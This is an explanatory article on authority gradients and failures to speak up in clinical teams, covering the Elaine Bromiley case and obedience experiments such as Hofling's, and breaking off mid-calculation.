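# Authority gradients and failures to speak up in clinical teams

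## Rank, error and silence in clinical teams

An authority gradient is the difference in rank or perceived power between two members of a team. In hospitals, people use the term when a nurse, student or trainee doctor sees a senior colleague making a mistake and says nothing, or objects too mildly to stop it. Clinicians and psychologists have studied these failures through surveys, interviews and simulated emergencies, and hospitals have borrowed remedies from aviation. Teachers of the subject often cite a death in England in 2005.

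### The death of Elaine Bromiley

Elaine Bromiley, aged 37, went into an independent clinic on 29 March 2005 for a routine operation on her sinuses and nasal septum. According to the timeline in *Accidents will happen* (Campbell, 2016), the anaesthetic began at 8.35am. The consultant anaesthetist could not insert a laryngeal mask, a device that sits over the entrance to the windpipe, and within four minutes her oxygen saturation had fallen to 40 per cent (a healthy reading is above about 95). At about 8.43 he tried to pass a tube into the windpipe and failed. A second consultant anaesthetist and a consultant ear, nose and throat surgeon joined him, and they kept trying to intubate. A version of the mask designed to guide a tube finally went in at 9am.

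Anaesthetists call this emergency "can't intubate, can't ventilate". Under guidelines that existed at the time, the team should have stopped trying to intubate and given oxygen another way, if necessary through a cut in the front of the neck. Michael Harmer, the professor of anaesthesia who led the inquiry, found in *Independent Review on the Care Given to Mrs Elaine Bromiley* (2005) that the consultants had not followed the guidelines, that her oxygen saturation had stayed at or below 40 per cent for some 20 minutes, and that with the skills in the room a surgical airway would have been "very easy". The anaesthetist admitted to Harmer that he had no idea how much time had passed, as Leslie (2014) reports in *How mistakes can save lives*. Bromiley never regained consciousness. She died on 11 April, six days after her doctors withdrew life support, according to her husband in *The husband's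 story* (Bromiley, 2015).

At least three nurses were present and saw her blue face, the swings in her blood pressure and the convulsive movements of her arms. One nurse had a tracheostomy set brought in, the kit for opening the windpipe through the neck, and told the consultants it was there, but nobody answered. Another booked an intensive care bed, then cancelled it after getting a look that suggested she was overreacting. The nurses said afterwards that they had known what should happen but, as Campbell puts it, not how to broach the subject. None of the doctors named the emergency aloud either, according to LITFL's *Lessons from the Bromiley Case*, a commentary on an emergency medicine teaching site.

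The best-known details, the cancelled bed and the unanswered announcement, come from a corrected timeline that Martin Bromiley, the patient's husband, compiled from the inquiry's report and evidence at the inquest. In the inquiry's own findings, Harmer recorded that theatre staff had made all the equipment available, including the tracheostomy set, and that they "all seemed surprised" when nobody used it. The nurses also already knew the outcome when they recalled that morning, which tends to make a warning seem clearer than it was. Harmer thought it impossible to say with certainty that the patient would have lived if the doctors had opened her windpipe, though the coroner concluded that they should have considered doing so and done it.

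Even so, this is a poor example of plain silence, because the nurses did hint and the consultants did not take the hints in. Rank may explain much of that, but so may fixation, the narrowing of attention onto one task under stress. When Martin Bromiley, an airline pilot, read the report, he recognised a familiar set of causes, which he listed for Leslie as "Fixation error, time perception, hierarchy." He had been shocked to learn that nobody would investigate unless he sued or complained. The clinic commissioned the inquiry at his request, on terms that ruled out blame, and he later founded the Clinical Human Factors Group, a charity that works to reduce human error in health care. The problem continued after the case was publicised. The Association of Anaesthetists' *New guidance to reduce human error and improve safety* lists reluctance to challenge authority among the key factors in several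 deaths, including Elaine Bromiley's and, in 2020, Glenda Logsdail's.

### Who ranks where, and why

The senior clinician on a case, called a consultant in Britain and an attending in North America, has final responsibility for it. Residents, called trainees in Britain, are qualified doctors in specialist training. Senior clinicians supervise them, assess them and write the references their next post depends on. Medical students rank below residents. Nurses belong to a separate profession with its own managers, so a surgeon does not formally assess a theatre nurse, but the nurse carries out the surgeon's instructions and has to keep working with the surgeon afterwards.

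Formal rank often doesn't match experience. A nurse with twenty years in one operating theatre may recognise an emergency sooner than a new resident whose orders she is expected to follow. A surgeon and an anaesthetist may have equal formal rank, each with their own domain, but unequal authority in practice. Leslie describes an unwritten order with consultant surgeons at the top, anaesthetists next and nurses well below. Martin Bromiley told him that the hospital was by far the most hierarchical workplace he had encountered. This is one person's impression, though he has worked with experts from the military and other dangerous occupations.

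Because of how clinical work is divided, the first person to see that a plan is failing is often a junior member of the team without the authority to change it. A consultant sees many patients in a day, while a nurse stays with a few for a whole shift and residents cover the nights. In an operating theatre, the senior person is focused on the procedure, and the nurse may have a clear view of the monitor.

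Hierarchy still has its uses. When a patient is bleeding, somebody has to decide, because there is no time for six people to discuss it. Patients and courts need to know who is responsible for the decision. Residents are still learning, so some of their doubts will be mistaken, and supervisors need to be able to overrule them to protect patients. A mistaken challenge also takes time and attention when both are short, so more challenges are not always better.

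In the Bromiley case, LITFL faults the team for having no clear leader once the first anaesthetist lost control of events. Three consultants were working on one airway, and none was standing back to direct the team. In *Axing the totem pole*, the consultant anaesthetist Moneypenny calls for bringing down hospital hierarchies and describes the nurses' position correctly. But a flatter hierarchy would not by itself have given the team a leader.

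### The terms

The term "authority gradient" came to medicine from aviation, where investigators had noticed that captains and co-pilots could fail to communicate under stress when they differed widely in experience, perceived expertise or authority. MDDUS's *Risk*, an advice article from a British medical defence organisation, traces the idea's first use in medicine to *To Err Is Human*, the US Institute of Medicine's report on medical error. In 2004 Karen Cosby and Pat Croskerry devoted a paper to it, *Profiles in Patient Safety: Authority Gradients in Medical Error*, in the journal *Academic Emergency Medicine*. Perception matters as much as job title. The MDDUS article opens with a receptionist who thinks a decision is bad and concludes that it is "the doctor's call".

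Speaking up means raising a concern during care about a colleague's risky or mistaken action. Some researchers call it safety voice. Definitions vary in breadth, which affects how many instances a study counts. Kolbe, Burtscher and colleagues, in *Speaking Up Is Related to Better Team Performance in Simulated Anesthesia Inductions*, include any "questioning, correcting, or clarifying a current procedure", which covers much ordinary teamwork that challenges nobody.

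Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that nobody will be humiliated or punished for asking a question, raising a concern or admitting a mistake. The organisational researcher Amy Edmondson did most to establish the term, partly through work on hospital teams. An authority gradient is a difference in power between two people, whereas psychological safety describes the whole team, so a safe team can still have a steep gradient. A consultant may hold all the formal power and still have nurses who interrupt without hesitation. Harmer called for something close to this, suggesting that any member of theatre staff should feel "comfortable to make suggestions on treatment".

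### Five steps from error to correction

Five things must happen before a warning protects a patient. Someone must notice the action, judge it to be an error, decide it is worth raising and voice the concern. The senior person must then act on the warning.

The first step fails when a junior is looking elsewhere or does not know what to look for. A case on AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient safety site, illustrates a failure at the second step. A student saw a team skip the sterile preparation before a procedure on a child. He was surprised, but he was new to the setting, assumed that practice differed for children, and told nobody. His silence would have looked like deference to the surgeons, but he may have thought there was nothing to report.

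Doubts can also go unspoken at the third step, and not only among juniors. Srivastava (2013), in *Speaking up*, describes two physicians who discovered after a patient's death that each had privately questioned his fitness for surgery without saying so. The Bromiley nurses faltered at the fourth step, making a true statement about equipment instead of a recommendation. The fifth step can fail even when the words are clear enough. *Interprofessional Paediatric High-Fidelity Simulation Training*, a video study of student teams, records a nursing student asking whether a child's airway was misplaced. The medical student in charge replied that the airways were open. In several of the videos, the nursing students had much more experience with children than the medical students did.

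It matters to separate the steps because a remedy aimed at one cannot recover the warnings that fail at the others. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of the five steps, given that it has passed the one before. It gets through all five 59 per cent of the time ($0.9^5$). If only half of juniors who want to object find adequate words, and the other four steps stay at 90 per cent, the total falls to 33 per cent. A course that taught perfect wording would double that to 66 per cent, but a third of errors would still go uncorrected. Separating the steps also matters for diagnosis, because if we know only that the junior did not stop the error, we cannot tell which step failed.

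### How researchers study silence

Surveys reach many people cheaply and allow comparisons between professions or hospitals. But they record what people remember and intend, and people who say they would speak up may not do so during a night shift.

In *Communication Failures*, Sutcliffe, Lewton and Rosenthal (2004) interviewed 26 residents at a large American teaching hospital about recent mishaps and collected around 70, most of which involved poor communication. They concluded that the communication problems came from medicine's social and organisational structure as well as from lost information. Residents described hesitation, which they linked to hierarchy. But residents can only recount mishaps that they recognised. Interviews and surveys therefore miss errors that nobody noticed or that everybody took for normal practice, and they provide little evidence about the first two steps.

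Kolbe and colleagues rated videos of 31 nurse-resident pairs dealing with eight unexpected events during a simulated anaesthetic. ECRI's summary of the study, *Speak-Up Techniques Result in Improved Outcomes in Simulated Anesthesia Induction* (2012), reports that pairs that spoke up more also performed better technically. The title's "result in" is too strong for an observational study. Speaking up may improve performance, or capable pairs may simply find it easier to talk.

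Researchers stage errors to learn what people do when a superior is plainly wrong. They use a confederate, an actor or colleague with a scripted part, usually that of the senior clinician. The participant typically believes that the exercise is about teamwork or clinical skill. *Simulation-based education*, an article on deceiving learners with good intent, describes, for example, a confederate who draws up the wrong drug or pretends to have accidentally dislodged a breathing tube. Because every participant meets the same mistake, researchers can change one feature at a time. *Power and conflict* (Friedman, Hayter and Everett, 2015) kept the wrong decisions constant and scripted the senior anaesthetist to be either more hierarchical or more inclusive. Other studies add an interview, which helps to distinguish participants who saw the error and kept quiet from those who never saw it. *Facing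 hierarchy* did this with obstetric residents after a supervisor had made a dangerous decision about a woman in labour.

When a simulation uses actors, its results depend partly on their acting. *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* reports that its actors, cast as doctors, delivered a key line at the wrong moment or several times over, and tended to be dismissive where the script called for authority. Students found the doctor's lack of urgency unconvincing, and the staff running the sessions wondered whether the doctor's mildness had made it easier to object. A simulation also puts no real patient, and usually no real career, at risk, and these two differences from practice could bias the result in opposite directions.

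In many of these experiments, raters give the participant's response an advocacy-inquiry score, usually from video. Advocacy means saying what one sees and thinks, and inquiry means asking for the other person's reasoning. The sample responses below assume that a senior doctor keeps trying to intubate while the patient's oxygen level falls.

| Score | What the participant does | Sample response |
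|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says nothing | (silence) |
| 2 | Makes an oblique remark | "Saturation is 85." |
| 3 | Asks about the plan, or suggests an alternative | "Do you want to go back to the mask?" |
| 4 | Asks or argues repeatedly and opens a discussion | "It's still dropping. Shouldn't we stop and use the mask? What if this attempt fails too?" |
| 5 | States the concern crisply and asks for a response | "I'm not comfortable with this oxygen level. We need to stop and ventilate. Do you see a reason not to?" |
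| 6 | Acts to stop the error or goes around the senior doctor | "I'm calling for help, and I'm taking over the mask." |

On this scale, a nurse who announces that the tracheostomy set has arrived would probably score 2. The numbers are ranks, so the distance from 1 to 2 need not equal the distance from 5 to 6. Some experimenters use a stricter yes-or-no test that counts a success only after three explicit challenges, so two studies can report quite different rates of speaking up from similar behaviour. A score of 1 is the hardest to interpret because it covers both participants who were afraid to speak and those who noticed nothing. The scale also gives higher scores to more direct speech. *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, a study of indirect communication about errors, disputes the assumption that explicit words are always better. When a conscious patient is listening, a quiet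 hint that the senior doctor understands may do more good than a direct statement that would score 5.

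## How often staff follow a senior clinician's wrong order

Hospital records can't show how often staff follow a wrong order, because an order that nobody questions usually leaves no trace in them. In four experiments, the first from 1966, researchers instead staged a senior doctor's error and counted how many nurses, students or whole teams went along with it. The results varied widely, from 2 of 18 nurses to 21 of 22.

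### The telephone call about Astroten

The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and four colleagues ran the first experiment, published as *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), to see what nurses on a real ward would do when a doctor gave an order that could harm a patient. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, an account on a teaching site, a researcher telephoned each of 22 nurses on duty and introduced himself as Dr Smith from psychiatry. None of them had met him. He asked each nurse to look in the medicine cabinet for Astroten, a drug the researchers had invented. The pills were sugar, and the label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg.

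Dr Smith told the nurse to give 20 mg to a patient, "Mr Jones". He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation when he arrived, in about ten minutes. A hidden observer on the ward stopped the trial when the nurse had the drug and was approaching the patient. The trial also ended if the nurse began to contact another professional or if ten minutes passed.

The nurses had four grounds for refusing, none of which took specialist knowledge to recognise. They did not know the caller, hospital rules did not allow medication on a telephone instruction, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and the dose was twice the limit printed on the box. Even so, 21 of the 22 set out to give the drug, and only one nurse asked who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward. Afterwards the nurses reported embarrassment, mild anxiety and guilt, according to JoVE, a publisher of teaching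 videos about experiments.

In interviews within about half an hour of each call, few if any of the 21 nurses described recognising a mistake and lacking the nerve to object. About half had not noticed that the dose was too high. The rest had noticed but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. In terms of the five steps from error to correction, the first group failed to notice and the second failed to judge the order an error. These accounts fit badly with the usual retelling, in which the nurses knew better and obeyed anyway.

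The nurses' accounts may not be the whole truth. A nurse just stopped by an observer on the way to a patient might find it easier to say "I didn't see the label" than "I didn't dare refuse". The nurses also told the interviewers that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused. Fear of annoying doctors could have gradually led nurses to stop following the rule long before Dr Smith rang, so that taking his order was routine.

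Hofling's team made every call the same way, so their data cannot separate the effect of a doctor's authority from the effects of habit, hurry and having nobody to ask. The sample was also small. With 21 of 22 nurses complying, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 77 per cent to almost 100. The study describes nurses in the United States in the mid-1960s, before electronic prescriptions, pharmacists' checks and rules requiring staff to read orders back to the caller.

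### The same order with a familiar drug

Eleven years later Rank and Jacobson (1977) tried the telephone call again, in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*. They rang 18 nurses and ordered an overdose, but they made the situation more like ordinary practice. As Simply Psychology describes it, they changed three conditions:

- The caller used the name of a real physician whom the nurses knew.
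- The drug was Valium, a sedative that the nurses had handled before.
- The nurses were free to consult colleagues.

This time only 2 of the 18 nurses prepared to give the overdose. Chance cannot plausibly explain a drop from 95 to 11 per cent, even with samples this small. The confidence interval for the lower rate runs from about 1 to 35 per cent, far below Hofling's 95 per cent. Rank and Jacobson concluded that nurses who know a drug's toxic effects and can interact naturally with colleagues will not give an overdose merely because a physician orders it. That is a little too strong, since two nurses nearly did and the true rate could be as high as one in three.

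The result does not show which of the changes caused the drop. Three conditions, each present or absent, make eight combinations, and the two experiments cover only the one with none of the conditions and the one with all three. The familiar drug could account for the whole drop, because a nurse who has given Valium many times sees at once that the dose is wrong. The colleagues could account for it instead. Or neither might have much effect alone, if a nurse needs both a suspicion and somebody to confirm it. JoVE credits the opportunity to discuss the decision with others, but the data support that explanation no more than the other two.

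Giving a familiar physician's name could well make a nurse more willing to comply, since not knowing the caller is a good reason to refuse. If so, one of the three changes raised compliance, and the other two lowered it by more than the overall drop. Rank and Jacobson also ran their study a decade later with different nurses, and attitudes to doctors may have shifted in the meantime. To find out which changes mattered, researchers would have to phone nurses under several of the missing combinations, assigning each nurse to one at random. With 18 or 22 nurses in total, each combination would get only two or three.

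### A wrong dose during a resuscitation

In *Errors During Resuscitation*, Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment with 48 teams from several hospitals. Each team treated a simulated infant with a dangerously fast heart rhythm that had not responded to treatment. Partway through, a confederate playing a senior physician walked in and ordered procainamide, a drug that steadies the heart's rhythm, at the wrong dose and by the wrong method of delivery. Half of the teams (24) followed the order.

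The teams included several professions. A registry record reproduced by Syfrah is probably from the larger trial that included this experiment. It describes teams of residents, nurses and respiratory therapists (specialists in breathing support), with nurses and therapists certified for resuscitation work. It excludes attendings, so if the record is from the same project, the actor outranked everyone else in the room.

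Teams followed the order more often when they scored low for challenging it, on a version of the advocacy-inquiry scale, and when raters watching the video judged the confederate's behavior to be more hierarchical. Compliance also differed between hospitals, which Delaloye and colleagues took as a hint that something about the institution affects it.

The association with challenging is statistically the strongest of the three but the least informative. A team that talks the senior doctor out of an order does not then follow it, so the measures of challenging and following the order partly record the same event. The association with the actor's manner is more interesting, but nobody assigned that manner to teams at random. An actor may grow more commanding when a team doesn't resist and soften when it is sceptical, in which case the team would influence the actor's manner at least as much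 as the reverse. The difference between hospitals could reflect local culture, local training, or which actor played the part at each site.

Delaloye's master's thesis, *An Exploration of Deference Behaviours Exhibited within the Paediatric Resuscitation Environment* (2017), distinguishes four responses to a senior's order: obedience, conformity, compromise and rejection. Counting orders only as followed or not followed leaves out compromises, such as when a team gives the drug but corrects the dose.

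### A doctor who would not stop intubating

In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, Efrem Violato and colleagues studied 59 Canadian students, 40 in respiratory therapy and 19 training as advanced paramedics. Each student came in alone to help a senior physician with a difficult intubation. The physician, played by an actor, kept trying to pass the tube while the mannequin's oxygen level fell, and he ignored or brushed off questions and offers of help. At some point he was supposed to say that he was ultimately responsible for what happened.

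Of the 59 students, 38 (64 per cent) challenged him directly and 21 did not. A direct challenge meant saying that the procedure was unsafe, telling the doctor to stop, or announcing a change of course in an assertive tone. Questions and suggestions did not count. The responses that counted correspond to the top two levels of the advocacy-inquiry scale, which Sydor and colleagues had used in their blood transfusion experiment.

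So the 21 did speak. Violato and colleagues judged from the videos that every participant realised the patient was in danger, and almost all of them read the oxygen level aloud. Students who never made a direct challenge averaged four questions or suggestions and five readings of the oxygen level, compared with three of each among those who did. The first group had more time to speak, since their sessions lasted 123 seconds on average against 77, and both groups made between four and five remarks a minute. The groups differed in whether students moved from remarks to a demand. One student said that the tube seemed to be the wrong way round but still did not tell the doctor to stop.

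Some of the 21 might have challenged the order if they had been given another minute. The staff running the sessions aimed for about two minutes and could extend a session if a challenge seemed near. But the shortest session without a challenge lasted 73 seconds, and half of the successful challengers needed more than 75. In a real emergency, a patient whose oxygen is falling may not be able to wait that extra minute.

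It is hard to tell whether the doctor's line about responsibility held students back, because the ten who challenged him early enough never heard it. The quickest challengers were therefore missing from the group who heard it, whatever the line's effect. All 21 students who failed to challenge him had heard it, which the researchers took as a sign that it held people back. Some students did retreat on hearing the line, but 28 of the 49 who heard it went on to challenge him, and a couple told him that they were responsible for the patient too. A proper test would have him say it to half the students, always at the same moment.

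The first of the experiment's two planned comparisons tested a writing task. A week before the simulation, a random half of the students wrote about how obedience could lead to a medical error and what they would do to prevent one. The others wrote about a holiday, a favourite place to study or a pastime. The task was based on the idea that people who say they would speak up will want to act consistently with that description. It made no detectable difference. With about 30 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect, and all the students had recently had lessons on speaking up, which may have left little for a short essay to add. Still, the result does not support the hope that a short written exercise is enough to get people to speak up. Violato later ran a trial of training in 2024.

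In the second comparison, an actress played the patient's distressed sister for some of the students, questioning the doctor and the student and speaking to the patient. Of the 29 students with the sister present, 25 challenged the doctor, compared with 13 of the 30 without her. The researchers had expected her to make challenges rarer by raising the students' cognitive load, the amount they had to keep in mind at once. This expectation was consistent with Delaloye's finding that deferring to a senior helped staff to manage their load and concentrate on a single task.

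Most of the gap came from the respiratory therapy students: 17 of 20 challenged the doctor when she was there, and 6 of 20 when she was not. Among the paramedics, 8 of 9 and 7 of 10 did so. Violato and colleagues concluded that load affected the students and not the paramedics, but 19 paramedics are too few to support that conclusion. The paramedics also challenged the doctor less often when she was not there, and the difference between the two professions in the effect of load was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

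The worried sister's presence made a challenge more likely, but this probably doesn't tell us much about cognitive load, which nobody measured. She may have drawn attention to the falling oxygen, as the researchers suggest, since the respiratory therapy students tended to stand back from the bed and wait for direction. She also gave the student an ally of sorts, because she too was unhappy with the doctor, and she sometimes asked the student outright whether they knew what to do. A burden of the same size without the worry, such as a second alarm or a form to fill in, might not have the same effect.

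Personal traits did little to predict who would challenge the order. A model built from the students' questionnaires was right about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for simply assuming that everyone would challenge. A student's general respect for authority did not predict the outcome, and students who felt more confident about managing an airway were, if anything, less likely to challenge. The paramedics challenged more often than the respiratory therapy students (15 of 19 against 23 of 40), although they had less than half as many hours of airway practice. They also had far more weeks of clinical work, which fits the idea that experience with patients and colleagues matters more for speaking up than airway practice does, though paramedics and respiratory therapists differ in other ways too.

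### Why there is no single rate

Set side by side, the four experiments turn out to have counted quite different things.

| Experiment | Who was tested | The order or error | Help available | What counted as going along | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofling and colleagues | Individual nurses on real wards | Unknown doctor telephones for twice the maximum dose of an unknown drug | Nobody at hand; contacting a colleague ended the trial | Taking the drug towards the patient | 21 of 22 |
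| Rank and Jacobson | Individual nurses on real wards | Known doctor's name, telephoned overdose of Valium | Colleagues, freely | Preparing to give the overdose | 2 of 18 |
| Delaloye and colleagues | Resuscitation teams in simulation | Senior doctor in the room orders wrong dose and delivery of procainamide | The rest of the team | Team follows the order | 24 of 48 |
| Violato and colleagues | Individual students in simulation | Senior doctor persists with a failing intubation | No clinical colleague; a distressed relative for about half | No direct challenge before the session ended | 21 of 59 |

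The combined rate from the last column, 68 out of 147 or 46 per cent, does not describe any one hospital or kind of order, because it depends on how many nurses each study tested. It would be higher if Hofling had tested more nurses and lower if Rank and Jacobson had, even if staff behaved no differently.

The studies also define compliance differently. Hofling counted nurses as compliant only if they did something wrong themselves, while Violato counted students as compliant if they failed to stop someone else. Nearly all of Violato's students would have counted as speaking up if any question or suggestion had been enough. Under Violato's stricter standard, a nurse in Hofling's study who hung up without objecting and then did nothing would have counted as compliant, even though the patient would have been safe.

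The share of teams that follow a wrong order also differs from the share of individuals who do, because one effective objector can be enough to save a whole team from an error. Suppose, for illustration, that a team has five members and that each would independently stop the order with probability $p$. The team follows the order with probability $(1-p)^5$, which equals one half when $p$ is about 0.13. In this example, if half of teams comply, about 87 per cent of individuals would do nothing effective to stop the order. Real colleagues influence one another, so the true figure could be well above or below 87 per cent.

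The experiments do support the claim that compliance depends on conditions. It was nearly universal when a nurse could not judge the drug, could not check the caller, was under time pressure and had nobody to ask, but rare when the nurse knew the drug and could talk to a colleague. Half of the resuscitation teams followed the order with colleagues all around them, so having other people present is not enough to prevent compliance. Perhaps familiarity with the drug mattered most, since staff give procainamide to infants far less often than ward nurses in the 1970s gave Valium. It is also easier to hang up a telephone than to contradict a senior doctor at the bedside. These are guesses from comparing experiments that differ in many ways at once. The distressed sister was the only feature of the situation that anyone varied within a single experiment.

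Research outside medicine gives firmer evidence that obedience depends on the situation. In Stanley Milgram's laboratory experiments, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Textbooks quote the version in which 65 per cent went to the maximum, but Milgram ran many versions. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 of them, with 740 participants, and found an overall rate of 43.6 per cent, with striking variation between versions. Eight features of the situation affected the rate, including how legitimate and how directive the experimenter was, how far away he was, and whether other people pressed the volunteer to disobey. A clinician's readiness to follow a wrong order probably also depends on the situation, so a hospital that wants to know its own rate will learn little from Hofling's 95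 per cent or Rank and Jacobson's 11 per cent.

### What simulation adds and removes

The two earlier experiments took place on working wards and the two later ones in simulation centres. Ethical concerns explain much of this change. Hofling's nurses did not know they were in a study, so they could not consent or withdraw, and they learned afterwards that they had nearly given a patient a double dose. A modern ethics committee would be unlikely to approve that without strict conditions, and it would not let anyone stage a failing intubation on a real patient.

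Simulation lets researchers study the dangerous cases. It also produces a recording, so two raters can score the same moment separately. Separate scoring is needed because deciding what counts as a challenge is hard. The two raters in Violato's experiment disagreed about 8 of the 59 students at first and settled those cases by discussion.

A ward's habits are much harder to reproduce in a simulation. The nurses in the 1966 study took orders by telephone because everyone did, and because a doctor who might ring again the next day expected it. An actor in a simulation centre has not worked with the nurse before and won't again. Whether that makes him easier to defy depends on the colleague he stands in for, since a nurse may fear one consultant but speak freely to another she has known for years.

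Participants also know that they are in an exercise, even if they don't know its purpose. Students expect instructors to build a session around a problem, and some will look for it. Violato's team told students that the research concerned personality and learning, then checked whether they suspected its real purpose. The researchers excluded data from one paramedic student who had guessed that the session would be about challenging authority. Part of the check took place before the simulation and may itself have hinted at the purpose, because students had to pick out familiar names from a list that included Milgram's. At the end, a few students said things like "Oh that was it" when they realised that a direct challenge would have ended the session.

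That awareness should make people bolder than they would be at work. If it does, the simulated rates of compliance are too low. But the students were also less experienced than most of the staff who would assist an anaesthetist in an emergency, which would tend to make the rates too high. The students did take the exercise seriously. They shifted from foot to foot, took deep breaths, moved towards the patient and backed off again, and many laughed with relief when it was over.

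### Predicting one's own courage

Hofling's team also described the telephone call to 21 student nurses and 12 graduate nurses at another hospital and asked what they would do. All 21 students and 10 of the 12 graduates, or 31 of 33, said they would refuse, but only 1 of the 22 nurses who were actually called refused. According to JoVE, several of the investigators had not expected many nurses to comply either.

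This comparison is weaker than it seems, because the questionnaire went to different people who worked somewhere else, and nearly two thirds of those who answered were still students. Leaving out the students helps a little. Of the 12 graduate nurses, 10 (83 per cent) said they would refuse, so the gap is still very large. But nobody randomly assigned nurses to take the call or to imagine it, so the size of the gap remains uncertain.

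A more basic reason to distrust such predictions is that a written scenario points out the error. Anyone who reads that the label lists 10 mg and the doctor wants 20 has been shown the discrepancy and can tell from the question that it matters. About half of the nurses who complied never noticed it. People can't foresee their own failure to notice something in plain view, so a questionnaire of this kind tests only whether they would object to an error that someone else has found for them. Social pressures also affect the answers, because refusing a doctor on paper has no consequences and reflects well on a nurse.

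Blass (1999) examined whether outsiders underestimate obedience in a review of 35 years of research, and two newer studies described by Simply Psychology also suggest that they do. In 2025 Mazzocco and colleagues had 414 adults read about Milgram's experiment and predict the outcome. The participants expected far less obedience than Milgram had found, and less from themselves than from other people. Telling half of them the original figure of 65 per cent did not significantly change their predictions about themselves. In an earlier survey by Violato, King and Bulut, some 70 health-professional students read four short scenarios. For each scenario, more of them than expected thought that the average student would behave worse than they would themselves. Neither group of researchers observed how the participants behaved in practice, so the size of the error among practising clinicians is still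 unknown.

Asking nurses about orders they have actually received avoids some of these problems. For *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, Krackow and Blass (1995) sent 500 registered nurses questionnaires about physicians' orders that the nurses had considered potentially harmful. According to JoVE's summary, those who had refused felt more personal responsibility than those who had complied. A real refusal is better evidence than an imagined one, but this method again leaves out orders that nobody recognised as harmful.

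Teachers can also misjudge whether their students will speak up. The students in Violato's experiment had practised speaking up in a critical incident a few weeks before they met the failing anaesthetist, but 21 of the 59 did not make a direct challenge. "They should have all spoken up," said one of the instructors who ran the sessions.

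## Why staff do not raise an error

A junior may stay silent because they missed the error, doubted their own judgement or decided that speaking was not worth the trouble.

### Not noticing

St.Pierre, Scholler and colleagues (2012), in *Äußern Assistenzärzte und Pflegekräfte sicherheitsrelevante Bedenken?* ("Do residents and nurses voice safety-relevant concerns?"), separated these reasons by asking participants about each mistake their attending made. They tested 41 residents and 18 nurses from the anaesthesia department of a German university hospital, in 18 teams. Each team worked under a real attending from the same department. After three ordinary scenarios with the team, the attending was secretly briefed by the researchers to make seven mistakes in the fourth.

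The patient, a company director on first-name terms with the head of the department, needed an operation for a suspected bowel obstruction. Staff could correct four of the seven mistakes without speaking, for instance by turning on the oxygen supply, but had to speak up to correct the other three. The attending left a stomach tube in place and asked for succinylcholine, a muscle relaxant that can stop the heart when a patient's potassium is high, although the anaesthetic record showed that this patient's was. When the patient's blood pressure collapsed, the attending ordered metoprolol, a drug that lowers it further. The attendings had instructions to ignore hints and half-hearted objections but to give way to a clear objection.

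Afterwards the researchers asked every participant about every mistake. Three of the mistakes required participants to speak up. Out of every 100 chances to object to these, participants missed the mistake in about 34, noticed it but said nothing in about 47 (72 per cent of those they noticed), and spoke up in about 19. Only seven or eight of the 19 objections were clear enough to stop the attending.

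Noticing more did not lead people to object more. Nearly half of the participants missed the stomach tube, while only about a quarter missed the metoprolol. But 64 per cent noticed the metoprolol order and said nothing, and just one person objected to it clearly. St.Pierre and colleagues report that the patient received the drug in 98.3 per cent of cases. This must be the share of participants who did not stop the order, because no number of patients out of the 18 simulated gives that percentage. If one clear objection was enough to stop the order, 17 of the 18 patients got the metoprolol.

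Staff miss errors partly because they are busy with their own work. A nurse drawing up drugs is not watching the valves on the anaesthetic machine. Staff also have to expect a step to notice that it is missing, which St.Pierre and colleagues argue is hard where every attending does things differently. A skipped check does not look like an error where skipping it is normal, and one participant estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of attendings skipped the machine check before an anaesthetic.

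Other accounts also suggest that some staff stay silent because they miss the hazard. For *The ideal-reality gap*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 nurse managers, most of them head nurses, at a hospital in Jiangsu, China. One manager said that when nurses fail to report a hazard, it is often because they did not realise it was one. About half of the nurses who followed Hofling's telephoned order had likewise not noticed that the dose was excessive.

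The German figure of 34 per cent may be too high, since some participants, like Hofling's nurses, may have found it easier to admit to missing an error than to lacking the courage to speak up. St.Pierre and colleagues thought this unlikely, because participants seemed to treat speaking up as a new idea rather than a duty they had neglected. But the attending sat in on the discussion, which gave participants a reason to choose the less awkward answer.

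### Doubting one's own judgement

The researchers also used open questions to ask participants why they had kept quiet about problems they had noticed, then sorted the answers into groups.

| Reason for silence | Share | What participants meant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | Could not say why |
| Puzzlement | 23% | The order made no sense to them, but they left it there |
| Blind trust | 12% | They had never known this attending to make a mistake |
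| Authority | 12% | The attending had ordered it, so the matter was closed |
| Rules often broken | 8% | Attendings regularly ignored the protocol anyway |
| Not responsible | 6% | This was a private patient of high standing |
| Lost for words | 2% | They did not know how to say it |

Puzzlement and blind trust together account for 35 per cent, nearly three times the share for authority. The paper's English abstract describes all of these people as having noticed a discrepancy with their own knowledge and decided not to address it. In the full German text, this description applies only to those who were puzzled. Those who trusted blindly said they had not compared the order with what they knew.

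Some participants who knew the danger of giving succinylcholine to a patient with high potassium still did not challenge it, even though they had helped to resuscitate a real patient after the same mistake. The most common explanation was that the attending would know what he or she was doing. St.Pierre and colleagues conclude that an attending's good reputation can keep a team from speaking up, just as a bad temper can, so able and approachable attendings may also go uncorrected.

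Schwappach and Gehring (2014), in *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, reported similar accounts from 32 doctors and nurses in seven Swiss cancer units. When the person who seemed to be making a mistake was far more experienced, observers began to doubt whether they had understood the situation or whether it was dangerous. One resident wondered whether challenging a senior colleague meant stepping into shoes that were too large.

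Such deference can be quite reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that a senior and a junior doctor each answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient is fit for surgery. The senior is right 90 per cent of the time and the junior 75 per cent, and their errors are independent. Over 1,000 questions we would expect this:

| | Junior right | Junior wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Senior right** | 675 | 225 |
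| **Senior wrong** | 75 | 25 |

They disagree 300 times, and the junior is right in 75 of those:

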